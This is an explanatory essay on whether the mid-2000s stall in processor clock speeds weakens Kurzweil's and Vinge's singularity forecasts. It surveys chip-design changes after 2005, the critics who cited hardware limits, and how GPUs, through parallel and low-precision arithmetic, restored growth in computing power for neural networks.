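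He also compared his law to thermodynamics, as he had in the 2007 talk. Nobody can predict the path of one gas molecule, but the behaviour of the whole gas is very predictable. He argued that computing likewise improves smoothly as a whole, even though individual companies and projects succeed or fail unpredictably. The comparison works for small improvements, which thousands of teams make more or less independently, but works badly for a change of paradigm, which is one large event. Chip makers are also not independent when they all depend on the same physics. Intel, AMD and Sun ran into the heat problem within a few years of one another, so averaging over the three companies would not have hidden it.

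In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil keeps his dates of 2029 and 2045. He still expects new materials or three-dimensional computing to take over once transistors can't shrink any further. But his main chart now runs from a 1939 relay computer to AI chips that Google rents out, and he relies mostly on the measured growth of computing per dollar. This argument is stronger than one that relies on nanotubes, because anyone can check that growth without deciding which paradigm a chip belongs to.

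### Does the pattern predict a successor?

Kurzweil's five paradigms include only four transitions from one technology to the next. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for cases with little evidence, puts the chance of another success at (s + 1)/(n + 2) after s successes in n trials. Four successes in four trials give 5/6, or 83 per cent. This estimate is encouraging for Kurzweil, but it is far from the certainty of a law and does not indicate when the next transition would happen.

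The count of four handovers depends on how the paradigms are divided. The first two could be counted as one, since relays are electromechanical devices, and so could the last two, since integrated circuits are made of transistors. That leaves two handovers, from moving parts to vacuum tubes and from tubes to transistors, and Laplace's rule then gives 75 per cent.

Kurzweil also found the pattern after the fact. He said in *Accelerating Intelligence* (2002) that it became apparent when he plotted 49 famous computing devices. Famous machines are mostly successful ones, and people study computing because it kept improving. A technology that never found a successor would not have produced such a chart. In the 1995 speech, he still called the whole trend since 1890 "Moore's law" and described it as "an essentially straight line" on a logarithmic scale. By 2001 he described Moore's law as only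 the fifth paradigm and the line as curving upward.

At the 2008 summit, the science journalist John Horgan pressed the point about selection by listing fields where progress had been flat, including nuclear fusion and gene therapy. Wood reports that Kurzweil agreed that not every technology grows exponentially, but said that technologies do once they become information sciences. This narrows the law to the cases that fit it best. Bess, in *Appendix L*, accepts that exponential growth can persist for a while in isolated fields, and gives Moore's law as his example, but he objects to applying such trends uncritically to history.

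The dates of the paradigms also fit Kurzweil's argument poorly. He claimed that the time between paradigm shifts, across all of technology, was halving every decade. Computing hardware changed paradigms three times in the roughly 25 years after 1940. Integrated circuits, the fifth paradigm, then lasted 60 years without being replaced, although growth within that paradigm was very fast.

Part of the reason may be that, as Moore objected, a successor has to match a mature technology almost at once. When transistors replaced vacuum tubes, electronic computers were only about 15 years old and few existed. Research pressure may increase funding for alternatives, but it also increases funding for improving silicon, where engineers already know how to get results.

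Kurzweil's argument does not establish when a successor will arrive. If computing power per dollar is forecast to double every year but stays flat for ten years, it ends up at about one-thousandth of the forecast level. Kurzweil argued that errors of this size matter little, calculating that even if he had underestimated the computing needs of a human brain by a factor of 1,000, the singularity would come only about eight years later. That assumes that growth continues at the forecast rate. At one doubling every two years, making up the same factor would take 20 years.

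### How chips changed after 2005

Engineers did make large changes to silicon chips after clock speeds stalled, and several of them use the third dimension.

| Change | In products since | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| New gate insulator and metal gate | 2007 | Reduces leakage through the insulator |
| Fin transistor | 2012 | Puts the gate on three sides of the silicon |
| Stacked flash memory | 2013 | Stores data in many layers on one chip |
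| Stacked main memory | 2015 | Moves data to the processor faster |
| Several processor chips in one package | 2017 | Replaces one large chip with cheaper small ones |
| Gate-all-around transistor | 2022 | Surrounds the silicon with the gate |

To reduce tunnelling, Intel replaced the silicon dioxide insulator with a material based on the metal hafnium, which lets the gate control the transistor through a thicker layer. Moore called this the biggest change in transistor technology since the late 1960s.

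The fin transistor helped reduce the other kind of leakage, which comes from a low threshold voltage. In this design, which Moore had expected in 2003, the gate covers three sides of a thin ridge of silicon that stands up from the surface. This gives the gate better control, so the current falls more sharply below the threshold, closer to the ideal of a tenfold reduction for every 60 millivolts. In a gate-all-around transistor, the gate completely surrounds several thin sheets of silicon. Samsung began making these transistors in 2022, and TSMC and Intel followed in 2025.

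These designs let chip makers lower the supply voltage again, but only to around 0.7 volts, from at most 1.2 volts in the 90-nanometre generation. What manufacturers call the 3-nanometre generation came nine generations later. Dennard scaling would have cut 1.2 volts to about 0.06 over those nine generations, so the new transistors reduced the heat problem but did not eliminate it.

Memory gained more from stacking. Samsung's first stacked flash chips had 24 layers of memory cells in 2013, and SK Hynix now makes chips with 321. Stacking flash is cheap because the manufacturer etches deep holes through all the layers at once instead of printing each layer separately. Kurzweil deserves some credit here, since his 2005 book described a company, Matrix Semiconductor, that was already selling memory chips with stacked layers.

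Making several small chips and connecting them in one package can be cheaper than making one large chip, because defects ruin a smaller share of small chips. AMD's 192-core server processor of 2024 contains twelve chips with 16 cores each, plus another that handles communication. Moore suggested in his 1965 article that building large systems from separately packaged parts might prove more economical.

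### A sixth paradigm or a longer fifth?

If a new paradigm requires a new kind of switch, none of these changes qualifies, because they all use silicon transistors that manufacturers print with light. Kurzweil was less strict. He counted the integrated circuit as a new paradigm even though it only combined existing transistors in a new way. By that standard, stacked flash memory could reasonably count as the start of a sixth paradigm, at least for storing data. Processors do not qualify, because their transistors still lie in essentially one layer.

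In the 1995 speech, Kurzweil described how chips might develop over the next three decades. A thousand layers of circuitry would provide ten doublings of performance, and lines 40 nanometres wide would provide another eight. Manufacturers reached 40 nanometres in about 15 years and went on to finer lines. But processors never reached a thousand layers, and stacking circuitry contributed much less than he expected.

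Heat is the main obstacle to computing in three dimensions. If one layer of logic gives off 100 watts, ten layers stacked on the same small area give off 1,000, and a thousand give off 100,000. Flash memory avoids this problem because only a few of its cells are active at any moment. In his speech, Kurzweil assumed superconducting circuits that produce no heat, but commercial processors don't use them. The brain can pack its connections in three dimensions because they work slowly, and it needs only about 20 watts. Three-dimensional computing therefore runs into the same problem that stopped clock speeds from rising, unless each operation uses far less energy.

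AMD encountered the difficulty of stacking chips on a small scale in 2022, when it began selling desktop processors with an extra memory chip on top of the cores. The memory made the cores harder to cool, so AMD had to lower their top clock speed. Two years later it moved the memory underneath. Chip makers are also developing pairs of transistors stacked one on top of the other, but commercial processors don't use them yet.

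The more radical candidates have mostly remained in laboratories or found specialized uses.

| Candidate | What Kurzweil reported by 2005 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon nanotubes | Circuits at 2.5 GHz and a wafer with ten billion junctions | Experimental processors with thousands of transistors |
| Single molecules | Experimental switches and memory | No commercial logic |
| DNA | 660 trillion calculations a second in two spoonfuls of liquid | Laboratory research |
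| Electron spin | Memory chips due within a few years | Memory on sale for specialized uses |
| Light | Eight trillion calculations a second with 256 lasers | Used mainly to carry data between machines and chips |
| Quantum computing | About ten qubits | More than 1,000 qubits, for special problems |

Molecular electronics came closest to a useful device in 2007, when researchers in California built a 160,000-bit memory from rotaxanes, molecules in which a ring is threaded on an axle. Many of the bits did not work, and the memory did not lead to a commercial product.

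Nanotube logic has advanced further, but slowly. Stanford engineers built a simple nanotube computer with 178 transistors in 2013. In 2019, a group at MIT built a processor with more than 14,000, about half as many as Intel's 8086 had in 1978. The group then moved its process into commercial chip factories, which suggests that nanotubes may first appear alongside silicon instead of replacing it. In 2005, Moore had asked whether anyone could connect a billion nanotube transistors. The 2019 processor had about one 70,000th of that number.

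## Who used the stall against the singularity, and does the argument hold?

Few published critics of the singularity used the stall in clock speeds. Blog commenters cited it most directly, while the better-known critics wrote about software, the brain or exponential growth in general.

### Critics who cited clock speed

In September 2005, just after Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* came out, the Australian economist John Quiggin discussed it on the group blog Crooked Timber. In *The singularity and the knife-edge* (John Q, 2005), he wrote that he saw no noticeable slowdown in computing, and he took chip speed to be doubling every two years.

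A commenter called jw disagreed. Intel's fastest processor, the 3.8 GHz Pentium 4, was almost a year old and ran only about a quarter faster than the 3.0 GHz model of two years earlier. The long-run trend predicted a gain of about 74 per cent over those two years. jw blamed heat and leakage current. Another commenter, Brackdurf, added that Intel and IBM had been stuck for at least a year. He suggested that Kurzweil might become famous for a book that relied on Moore's law and came out in the year the law stopped working. This simple form of the argument from the stall confuses clock speed with the number of components on a chip, which kept rising for years.

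A third commenter, tom lynch, was more careful. He pointed out that multicore processors make software harder to write and that some tasks are hard to divide among cores, and he took the change as an early sign that Moore's law would slow down. A reader called bago gave the usual answer the same day, that engineers who reach one limit try other approaches and that many cores on many chips could work as a single, more powerful machine.

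Ten years later, a writer for the electronics site Hackaday declared that Moore's law had ended "sometime around 2005". The writer's evidence included flat clock speeds and a comparison of Intel's Core i7 processors that supposedly showed no improvement between 2005 and 2015, although Intel didn't sell a Core i7 until 2008. Readers objected that transistor counts had stayed on trend, and noted that Intel had used many of the new transistors for a graphics processor on the same chip, which a test of the main processor doesn't measure. The writer mentioned Kurzweil once, for applying exponential growth to computing power in general, but drew no conclusion about the singularity.

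An anonymous commenter on Boing Boing's *Critical perspectives on the Singularity from eminent computer scientist Ed Felten* claimed that heat had already broken Moore's law, because manufacturers could halve the size of transistors but could not fit twice as many into the same space. In fact, manufacturers did fit twice as many into the same space.

### Critics who cited other limits

John Markoff, the *New York Times* reporter who had written about Intel's "thermal wall" in 2004, made the clearest case from hardware. In *The Next Wave*, Markoff (2015) said that the fear of self-aware machines depends on exponential growth in the chip industry, and that this growth had "clearly paused" because "in the last two years, the price of each transistor has stopped falling". He knew about the stall in clock speeds, but transistor price is a better measure because Kurzweil's thesis is about how much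 computing a dollar buys. Two years is a short record, however, and Markoff allowed that the pause might not last. He also mentioned Kurzweil's reply that another technology will take over from silicon, and said "Maybe he's right", but that it wasn't happening yet.

Markoff returned to the subject in April 2016, a month after Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. In *When Is the Singularity?*, Markoff (2016) told *Times* readers that the singularity would probably not come in their lifetimes. He called the idea "predicated on Moore's Law", which seemed to be "on the verge of stalling", in a passage reprinted in Hot Air's *When is the Singularity?*. Clock speeds had barely risen for more than a decade by then, so he must have meant some other trend that was still continuing. He also cited gaps in brain science and AI's record of broken promises. In 1958 the *Times*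 had forecast that the US Navy would have a thinking machine in about a year, for about $100,000.

The German philosopher Alfred Nordmann also wrote about future limits. In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), he said that the chip industry had never denied that Moore's law "will finally come up against physical limits", whereas believers in the singularity extended it indefinitely. He did not mention clock speeds, which by then had been flat for more than three years. His main complaint was that people take a growth curve from one field and apply it to others.

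One of his examples was sending thoughts to a computer. Researchers had raised the rate from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 in 2006, or about five letters a minute, and enthusiasts expected it to match speech by 2020. Continued exponential growth would have brought it to about 180,000 letters a minute by then, and linear growth to about 22. Neither is close to the speed of speech, so the forecast did not follow from the two measurements. Nordmann's own objection was that people have to concentrate hard to send each bit, which no trend line takes into account.

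The physicist Theodore Modis made the most general argument. Every exponential curve that describes real growth, wrote Modis (2011), in *There Will Be No Singularity*, is part of an S-curve. The standard formula for such a curve is

N = M / (1 + e^(−rt))

where M is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate and t is the time since the halfway point. Early on, N is almost the same as the exponential M × e^(rt). It then falls behind by the same percentage as the share of the ceiling it has reached, so at 13 per cent of the ceiling it is 13 per cent below the exponential. Modis considered this about the latest point at which growth could still seem to be taking off. From there the quantity can grow only about 7.7-fold before it reaches the ceiling. This is why Modis, in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, allowed roughly one more factor of ten.

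Clock speeds fit Modis's argument well, since they have risen only about 1.6-fold since 2004. Transistor counts do not fit if their growth is also supposed to have slowed that year, since Apple's M2 of 2022 has 160 times as many transistors as Intel's Pentium 4 of 2004. All exponential growth must slow eventually, but one must already know the ceiling to calculate the date from the formula. Modis cited the gross domestic product of the United States as evidence that important trends had begun to slow, although clock speeds would have been a better example.

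Others mentioned hardware only in passing. The science-fiction writer Bruce Sterling wrote in a short 2013 piece for Edge that "computer hardware is not accelerating on any exponential runway", without saying what he had measured. The forum post *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* cites the limits of Moore's law in similarly general terms.

### Critics who accepted the growth of hardware

Paul Allen and Mark Greaves based their 2011 objection on software, not hardware. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their argument that the brain becomes harder to understand as scientists learn more about it, which they called the "complexity brake."

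Some sceptics conceded more about hardware than they had to. A physicist at West Texas A&M University, in Science Questions with Surprising Answers (2013), accepted that raw computing power was growing exponentially and denied only that technology as a whole was. The computer scientist Ed Felten, in Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, wrote that the "speed and capacity" of computers had doubled every 18 months for roughly fifty years. Single-thread performance had not doubled at that rate since about 2003.

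In *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), the quantum computing theorist Scott Aaronson gave five reasons for not worrying about the singularity, none of which involved the stall. His main reason was that researchers could not yet answer much easier questions that would have to be settled first.

*IEEE Spectrum*'s 2008 special report didn't use the stall either, though two of its sceptics, Moore and T.J. Rodgers of Cypress Semiconductor, had founded chip companies. Rodgers compared the singularity to extraterrestrial life, which he thought people would have seen by now if it existed.

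John Horgan, another sceptic in that report, estimated that the brain performs 10 quadrillion operations a second and expected supercomputers to pass that figure within a decade if trends continued. Japan's K computer passed it in 2011, with more than 700,000 cores running at 2 GHz, about half the clock speed of Intel's fastest chip in 2004. The K computer was too expensive to be good evidence about the price of computing, but it shows how little a supercomputer's total output depended on clock speed.

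### The argument in steps

None of these critics set out the argument from the stall in full. It needs two premises:

1. Forecasts of the singularity need computing power to keep growing exponentially.
2. Around 2005, clock speeds stopped growing exponentially, and growth in single-thread performance fell to less than half its old rate.
3. Therefore the forecasts lose their support.

The first premise is fair to the forecasters. In *The coming technological Singularity* (1993), Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and science-fiction writer who popularized the singularity before Kurzweil did, predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He said he based this "largely" on the steady progress of hardware. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (2005), Vinge said this growth has to continue "at least long enough to create our post-human successors", so it does not have to last forever.

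The second premise is also true, but it is about serial speed, the speed at which a processor runs one sequence of instructions. Kurzweil's charts plot calculations per second for a fixed sum of money, which extra cores can raise even when clock speed doesn't increase. Vinge measured progress the same way. In *Excerpts from The Spike*, Broderick (2001) recounts a 1995 talk in which Vinge began with the exponential growth of computing hardware per dollar.

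The conclusion doesn't follow, because "computing power" means operations per dollar in the first step and serial speed in the second. Denning (2017) describes the habit behind this mistake, which is using "Moore's law" to refer to the doubling of components, the doubling of speeds and the spread of new technologies.

Kurzweil is partly to blame for the confusion. In 2001, his first example of a return that grows exponentially was "chip speed". Anyone who takes that to mean clock speed can fairly say that the prediction failed within a few years. But his dates for the singularity depend on the charts, and a sceptic who wants to challenge those has to show that operations per dollar, not just clock speeds, stopped growing as forecast. Markoff tried to do this with his point about transistor prices.

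### Work that cannot be split

A weaker argument still holds for programs whose work cannot be divided among cores, however many operations a dollar buys. It counts against the singularity only if intelligence requires such programs, and the brain suggests that much of intelligence does not. A nerve impulse lasts about a millisecond, during which a 3.8 GHz processor goes through 3.8 million clock cycles. The brain makes up for its slow parts by working in parallel, as Kurzweil had pointed out.

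The argument is better suited to forecasts of a sudden singularity. Vinge's *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (2005) describes a "hard takeoff" as a transition that might take less than 100 hours. If each generation of machines designs the next, the generations have to come one after another. Some steps within each generation also have to run in sequence, such as a long simulation in which each moment depends on the last. Slow serial steps would lengthen the transition but not prevent it.

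The same reasoning applies to the rest of the computer. Robb Lutton, whose company had sold image-processing software to printers for 13 years, wrote in the Crooked Timber thread that his programs' speed had doubled about once a decade. He blamed memory, disks and the connections between them, which improved much more slowly than processors. At that rate, programs would become about 2.5 times as fast over 13 years, compared with about 90 times if speed doubled every two years. Another commenter identified this as an example of Amdahl's law. A chart of operations per dollar doesn't include these delays.

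### One broken curve

The stall also shows that a long record of exponential growth can end quickly. Clock speeds rose 400-fold between 1979 and 2001, and Intel planned its products assuming that speeds would keep rising. A forecaster relying only on that curve in 2001 would have had no reason to expect a break, and would soon have been badly wrong. Vinge told programmers in April 2005, "Don't buy a trend extrapolation, however sophisticated".

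The stall should reduce trust in Kurzweil's curves only to the extent that its cause also affects them. Heat, which stalled clock speeds, also limits how many operations a chip can perform each second, so clock speed and operations per dollar are not independent. But the voltage floor doesn't stop manufacturers from raising operations per dollar by making chips more cheaply or designing circuits that use less energy per operation.

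Kurzweil answered that individual trends always end and only the overall trend continues. If he is right, the stall in clock speeds is weak evidence against accelerating returns, but he also can't treat the preceding decades of rising clock speeds as strong evidence in favour.

### Vinge's condition

The most interesting surviving argument came from Vinge, a believer in the singularity. He wrote in 2008 that Moore's law could probably continue for some time if people kept wanting better hardware, and that this demand should last "as long as the software people can successfully exploit Moore's Law".

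He had spent several years working out what would happen if they couldn't. In his April 2005 talk, he proposed a half-joking "Murphy's counterpoint to Moore's Law", in which the greatest possible effectiveness of software (E) grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware (H):

E ∝ log H

Each doubling of H then adds the same amount to E. Hardware a thousand times better gives about ten such steps, and hardware a million times better gives only about twenty. Exponential progress in chips would produce steady, unexciting progress in what computers can do.

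*What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007) describes a scenario in which hardware progress also stops. Large projects meant to exploit new computers fail, some spectacularly. Customers then have less use for more advanced chips, so manufacturers slow their plans for improvement. "In effect, Moore's Law fails", Vinge wrote, even though no physical barrier may be in sight.

Quiggin's post suggests checking whether this is happening by asking if the amount of computing people buy grows faster than its price falls. He estimated that the price had fallen by a factor of about a million in thirty years and the number of computations had risen by even more, so total spending had gone up. If programmers could not use additional cores, purchases would grow more slowly than prices fell, and spending would shrink, leaving less money to develop the next generation of chips.

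Multicore processors made Vinge's condition harder to meet, because programmers had to rewrite ordinary programs to use several cores and could not do so for every program.

But demand alone was not enough. Intel had promised its customers a 4 GHz chip and expected to sell it, but gave up, in large part because of heat. Vinge's condition is necessary for hardware to keep improving, but the improvement must also be physically possible.

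### What a believer could accept

A believer could accept everything engineers said about the stall and still expect the singularity. In a talk, Vinge had already considered a future in which hardware levels off, and he thought some kinds of hardware would probably keep improving even then. He named memory and digital signal processing logic, which are simple structures repeated many times. Elsewhere in the talk, he listed neural networks among the older ideas for which "the hardware may be up to the promise".

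Slower hardware might not rule out a thinking machine either. In his essay *Technological Singularity*, Vinge mentions a possibility he considered far-fetched, that weaker hardware could run the equivalent of a human mind more slowly. On a computer a thousand times too slow, such a mind would take nearly three years to do a day's thinking.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who took the singularity very seriously, replied to Aaronson's post that Moore's law was no use for predicting AI, because AI depends on research breakthroughs that are very hard to time. Whether hardware stalls or keeps improving therefore has little bearing on his position, which also provides no basis for choosing a date.

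Kurzweil could not go as far as Yudkowsky, because he derived his dates of 2029 and 2045 from the growth of computing power. He could accept flat clock speeds and slow single-thread growth as long as operations per dollar kept rising at about the rate he forecast and programmers found important work that ran well in parallel.

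## Did graphics processors restore the growth in computing power?

Programmers found that neural networks, an important use of computers, run well in parallel, and the hardware for them came from computer games. Graphics processors (GPUs) brought growth in speed on such work back to roughly its 1990s rate, with only slightly faster clocks. Programs that depend on one fast sequence of instructions gained nothing from GPUs.

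### How a GPU gains speed

An ordinary processor (CPU) uses much of its area and energy to get through one sequence of instructions quickly. It predicts branches, reorders instructions and keeps data in large caches, so arithmetic is a small part of what it does. Bill Dally, chief scientist at Nvidia, the largest maker of GPUs for AI, gave an extreme example in *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023). Adding two 16-bit whole numbers takes 0.032 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), but on one phone processor core the complete instruction takes about 250.

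GPU designers leave out most of this machinery and fill the space with simple arithmetic units. On Nvidia's chips, one instruction applies to a group of 32 calculations, each with its own numbers, so the chip fetches and decodes it once instead of 32 times. This works badly when the calculations take different branches of a program. If the group splits evenly between two branches, the hardware runs one branch after the other, and half the group sits idle each time.

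A GPU also handles slow memory differently. Data can take several hundred clock cycles to arrive. A CPU reduces these waits by keeping data it will probably need in its cache, while a GPU has smaller caches for its size and does other work during the wait. Suppose each group of calculations runs for 20 cycles and then waits 400 cycles for data. With 21 groups in progress, each group still waits 400 cycles, but the arithmetic units never stop, because the other 20 groups take 400 cycles to run. This method needs a huge number of independent calculations, and Nvidia's H100 chip of 2022 can keep about 270,000 in progress.

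Engineers measure a GPU's speed in floating-point operations (arithmetic steps on numbers with a fractional part) per second, or FLOP/s. Each unit can do one multiplication and one addition per cycle, so

peak FLOP/s = units × clock speed × 2

Nvidia's C870, released in 2007, had 128 processing units running at 1.35 GHz and could perform 346 billion floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). The H100 has 16,896 units for 32-bit numbers, runs at up to 1.98 GHz, and can perform 66.9 trillion FLOP/s. The extra units account for a factor of 132 in this 194-fold gain, and the faster clock for a factor of only about 1.5. The H100's clock is about half as fast as the Pentium 4's was in 2004.

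### Why neural networks suit GPUs

A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting millions or billions of numbers called weights. It works in layers. Each output of a layer is a weighted sum of the layer's inputs, and computing all these sums for many examples at once is a matrix multiplication. To multiply matrix A by matrix B, one takes a row of A and a column of B, multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the products:

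C(i, j) = A(i, 1) × B(1, j) + A(i, 2) × B(2, j) + … + A(i, n) × B(n, j)

If both matrices have 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, the result has a million entries, and each takes 1,000 multiplications and additions. None of the entries depends on another, so a chip with enough units could compute them all at once. Every unit carries out the same instructions, and there are no branches to predict.

Matrix multiplication also uses each input many times. The billion multiplications in the example need only two million input numbers, because each number takes part in 1,000 of them. A chip that holds blocks of the matrices in its own small memories can therefore do a lot of arithmetic for each number it fetches.

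The layers have to run in order, since each needs the output of the one before. But a network may have only a hundred or so layers, with billions of calculations in each, so almost all of the work can be split among processors in Amdahl's sense. Neural networks also tolerate imprecise arithmetic, because small rounding errors in a sum of thousands of products partly cancel, and training can adjust the weights to make up for some of the rest.

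### From games to AlexNet

Computer games created the market for GPUs because the colour of each pixel can be calculated almost independently. Scientists who wanted to use the chips for other work at first had to express their calculations as drawing operations. In 2006 Nvidia replaced its specialized drawing units with uniform ones that could do general arithmetic, and in 2007 it released CUDA, software that let programmers use them from a version of C.

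The best-known early success of graphics processors in AI came in 2012. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet, a neural network with 60 million weights, to recognize objects in photographs. They used 1.2 million labelled pictures and two Nvidia GTX 580 gaming cards, which cost about $500 each. They split the network between the cards because it did not fit in one card's three gigabytes of memory. Training took five to six days.

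Their entry in that year's ImageNet competition combined several such networks. None of its five guesses was right for 15.3 per cent of the pictures, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. The GTX 580 chips they used each had 512 units running at about 1.5 GHz, less than half the clock speed that Intel had reached eight years earlier.

### Growth from 2007 to 2025

In January 2026 a group at MIT published a study of how quickly such chips had improved. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, collected the specifications of 102 GPUs that Nvidia had made for data centres, from the C870 to the B300 of 2025. For each quantity Y they fitted an exponential curve over time t in years:

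Y = α × e^(βt)

The logarithm of Y then follows a straight line with slope β. Annual growth is e^β − 1, and the doubling time is ln 2/β. For 16-bit operations β is about 0.48, which gives growth of 62 per cent a year and a doubling time of 1.43 years. They also fitted separate curves to the fastest GPU of each year.

| Quantity | Growth per year, all GPUs | Doubling time, all GPUs | Growth per year, fastest GPUs |
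|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 62% | 1.4 years | 69% |
| 32-bit operations per second | 51% | 1.7 years | 58% |
| 64-bit operations per second, on chips with many 64-bit units | 40% | 2.1 years | 41% |
| Memory capacity | 23% | 3.3 years | 30% |
| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 3.4 years | 30% |
| Power | 5% | 15 years | 9% |

The 32-bit rate is almost the same as the 52 per cent a year at which single-thread performance grew from 1986 to 2003. By this measure, GPUs restored the old growth rate and sustained it for 18 years.

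However, the comparison favors GPUs, because the older figure comes from timing real programs, whereas Del Sozzo and colleagues used Nvidia's stated peak speeds. A GPU can hold the clock speed needed to reach those peaks only for a limited time before it gets too hot, and few programs keep all of its processing units busy.

The 32-bit figures also include some lower-precision arithmetic. From 2020 the group counted a format called TF32, which takes in 32-bit numbers but drops 13 of their bits before multiplying. The H100's ordinary 32-bit units, which keep all the bits, are 194 times as fast as the C870's. That is growth of 42 per cent a year over 15 years, or a doubling every two years, which is slower than the old trend in single-thread performance but close to the pace of Moore's law.

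For scientific simulations that need 64-bit numbers, Nvidia's chips have become slower since the H100 of 2022. The B300 has very few 64-bit units because Nvidia used the space for the low-precision arithmetic that AI companies wanted. The best chip that Nvidia's rival AMD released in 2025 was 63 times as fast as the B300 at 64-bit arithmetic.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found growth of 36 per cent a year for 16-bit operations and 28 per cent for 32-bit, much slower than the MIT group found. Its study covered 170 devices, including many that few AI developers use, and counted ordinary units separately from Nvidia's newer matrix units. Del Sozzo and colleagues combined the two kinds because they compete for the same space on a chip. Their method is better for measuring how much faster AI hardware became, but worse as a basis for a forecast, because part of the growth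 was a jump when the matrix units arrived.

### Where the gains came from

Nvidia's own breakdown of the growth shows a faster rise than the MIT study because it measures later chips at lower precision. In the 2023 talk, Dally said that a single chip's speed at running trained neural networks had risen 1,000-fold in ten years. A year later, in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, Dally (2024) raised this to 5,000-fold in twelve years, after Nvidia had announced its B200 chip. The factors in his breakdowns are rounded and multiply to 1,000 and 4,800.

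| Source of the gain | 2012–2022 | 2012–2024 | Room for more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower numerical precision | 16 | 32 | Two more halvings at most, from 4 bits to 1 |
| Matrix instructions | 12.5 | 12.5 | Less than a factor of 1.3 |
| Smaller transistors | 2.5 | 3 | Repeatable, but slow |
| Sparsity | 2 | 2 | Only if networks still work with more zeros |
| Larger chips | – | 2 | Repeatable, at greater cost and power |

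Lower precision helps so much because the work of multiplying grows with the square of the number of digits. Multiplying two 32-digit binary numbers by hand takes 32 × 32, or 1,024, single-digit multiplications, while multiplying two 8-digit numbers takes 64. Circuits behave similarly. In Dally's figures, a 32-bit multiplier for whole numbers takes up 12 times the area of an 8-bit one and uses 15.5 times the energy. Shorter numbers also take less time to fetch from memory.

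Matrix instructions reduced the energy needed for each calculation. Dally estimated that a GPU uses about 30 picojoules to fetch and decode an instruction and load the numbers it works on, but only 1.5 for a 16-bit multiplication and addition, so overhead took 95 per cent of the energy. In 2017 Nvidia introduced tensor cores, units that multiply two small matrices in one instruction, with 64 multiplications in the first version. Such an instruction uses 110 picojoules for arithmetic and the same 30 for overhead, which lowers the energy per multiplication from 31.5 picojoules to about 2.2. This 14-fold saving is close to Dally's factor of 12.5.

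Sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero. Nvidia's chips can do this, doubling their peak speed, if at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. The industry newsletter SemiAnalysis says no one uses the feature, and that the H100's true 16-bit speed is 989 trillion operations per second rather than the 1,979 trillion Nvidia advertises. If SemiAnalysis is right, the 5,000-fold gain is 2,500-fold.

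Nvidia also has an interest in crediting its own designers, since another company, TSMC, makes its transistors. Nvidia's largest chips went from 7 billion transistors in 2012 to 208 billion in 2024, a 29-fold increase, but Dally attributes only a factor of six to smaller transistors and larger chips together. He may be counting how much less energy each transistor uses, because heat limits how many can work at once. Still, his other factors relied partly on the extra transistors.

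The choice of precision matters even more. Dally's comparison starts with 32-bit operations in 2012 and ends with 4-bit operations in 2024. The ordinary 32-bit speed of Nvidia's chips rose only 17-fold between 2012 and 2022, while his measure rose 1,000-fold. The larger figure fairly describes what users gained on neural networks that work equally well at lower precision, but it is irrelevant to other programs.

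Most of the gains thus came from parallel, low-precision arithmetic, the two features that Moore had ascribed to the brain in 2005.

### Gains that engineers can make only once

Moore lowered his forecast in 1975 because "cleverness" was almost exhausted, and the same reasoning applies to Nvidia's 5,000-fold gain. That gain is about twelve doublings, of which lower precision supplied five, matrix instructions between three and four, and smaller transistors fewer than two.

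A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, and designers cannot go below one bit. Matrix instructions have already cut overhead to about a fifth of the energy used, so removing the rest would improve efficiency by less than a third. By Dally's figures, smaller transistors and larger chips alone would have made Nvidia's chips six times as fast in twelve years, doubling their speed every 4.6 years instead of every year.

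Nvidia expects to find replacements. Merritt reports in *Heeding Huang's Law*, an article on the company's blog, that Dally was confident the rapid growth would continue. Merritt calls this growth Huang's law, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. One of Dally's proposals is to space the values of a 4-bit number logarithmically instead of evenly, which cuts the largest rounding error from 33 per cent to 9 per cent. That would let more networks run at 4 bits, but it does not remove the lower limit. In 2024 Dally predicted another tenfold gain in hardware efficiency from better number formats, more sparsity and less movement of data.

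Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that growth will continue at the rates they measured, because many of the improvements were short-term solutions that may soon bring diminishing returns. They also reject Huang's law as a basis for prediction. It mixes numerical precisions and so implies growth of 138 per cent a year, nearly twice their own highest estimate.

The newest hardware has not yet settled whether graphics processors restored the growth in computing power. In *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*, Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) reported that in early tests, a rack of Nvidia's next-generation Vera Rubin chips ran one language model with 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of the previous generation. That large gain measures the whole rack, including its memory, network and software, so it shows little about how much faster one chip does arithmetic.

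### Memory bandwidth

Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data to and from its main memory, has grown much more slowly than arithmetic speed. Between the C870 and the B300, peak speed rose about 6,400-fold and bandwidth 100-fold. In the time it takes to move one byte (eight bits), the C870 could do 4.5 operations, while the B300 can do about 290 at 16-bit precision. The B300 must do at least that many operations for each byte it moves to reach its peak speed.

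Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices of 16-bit numbers takes two billion operations and moves at least six million bytes, including the result. That is about 330 operations per byte, barely enough to keep a B300 fully busy. Work that does fewer operations per byte leaves part of the chip idle, a limit engineers call the memory wall.

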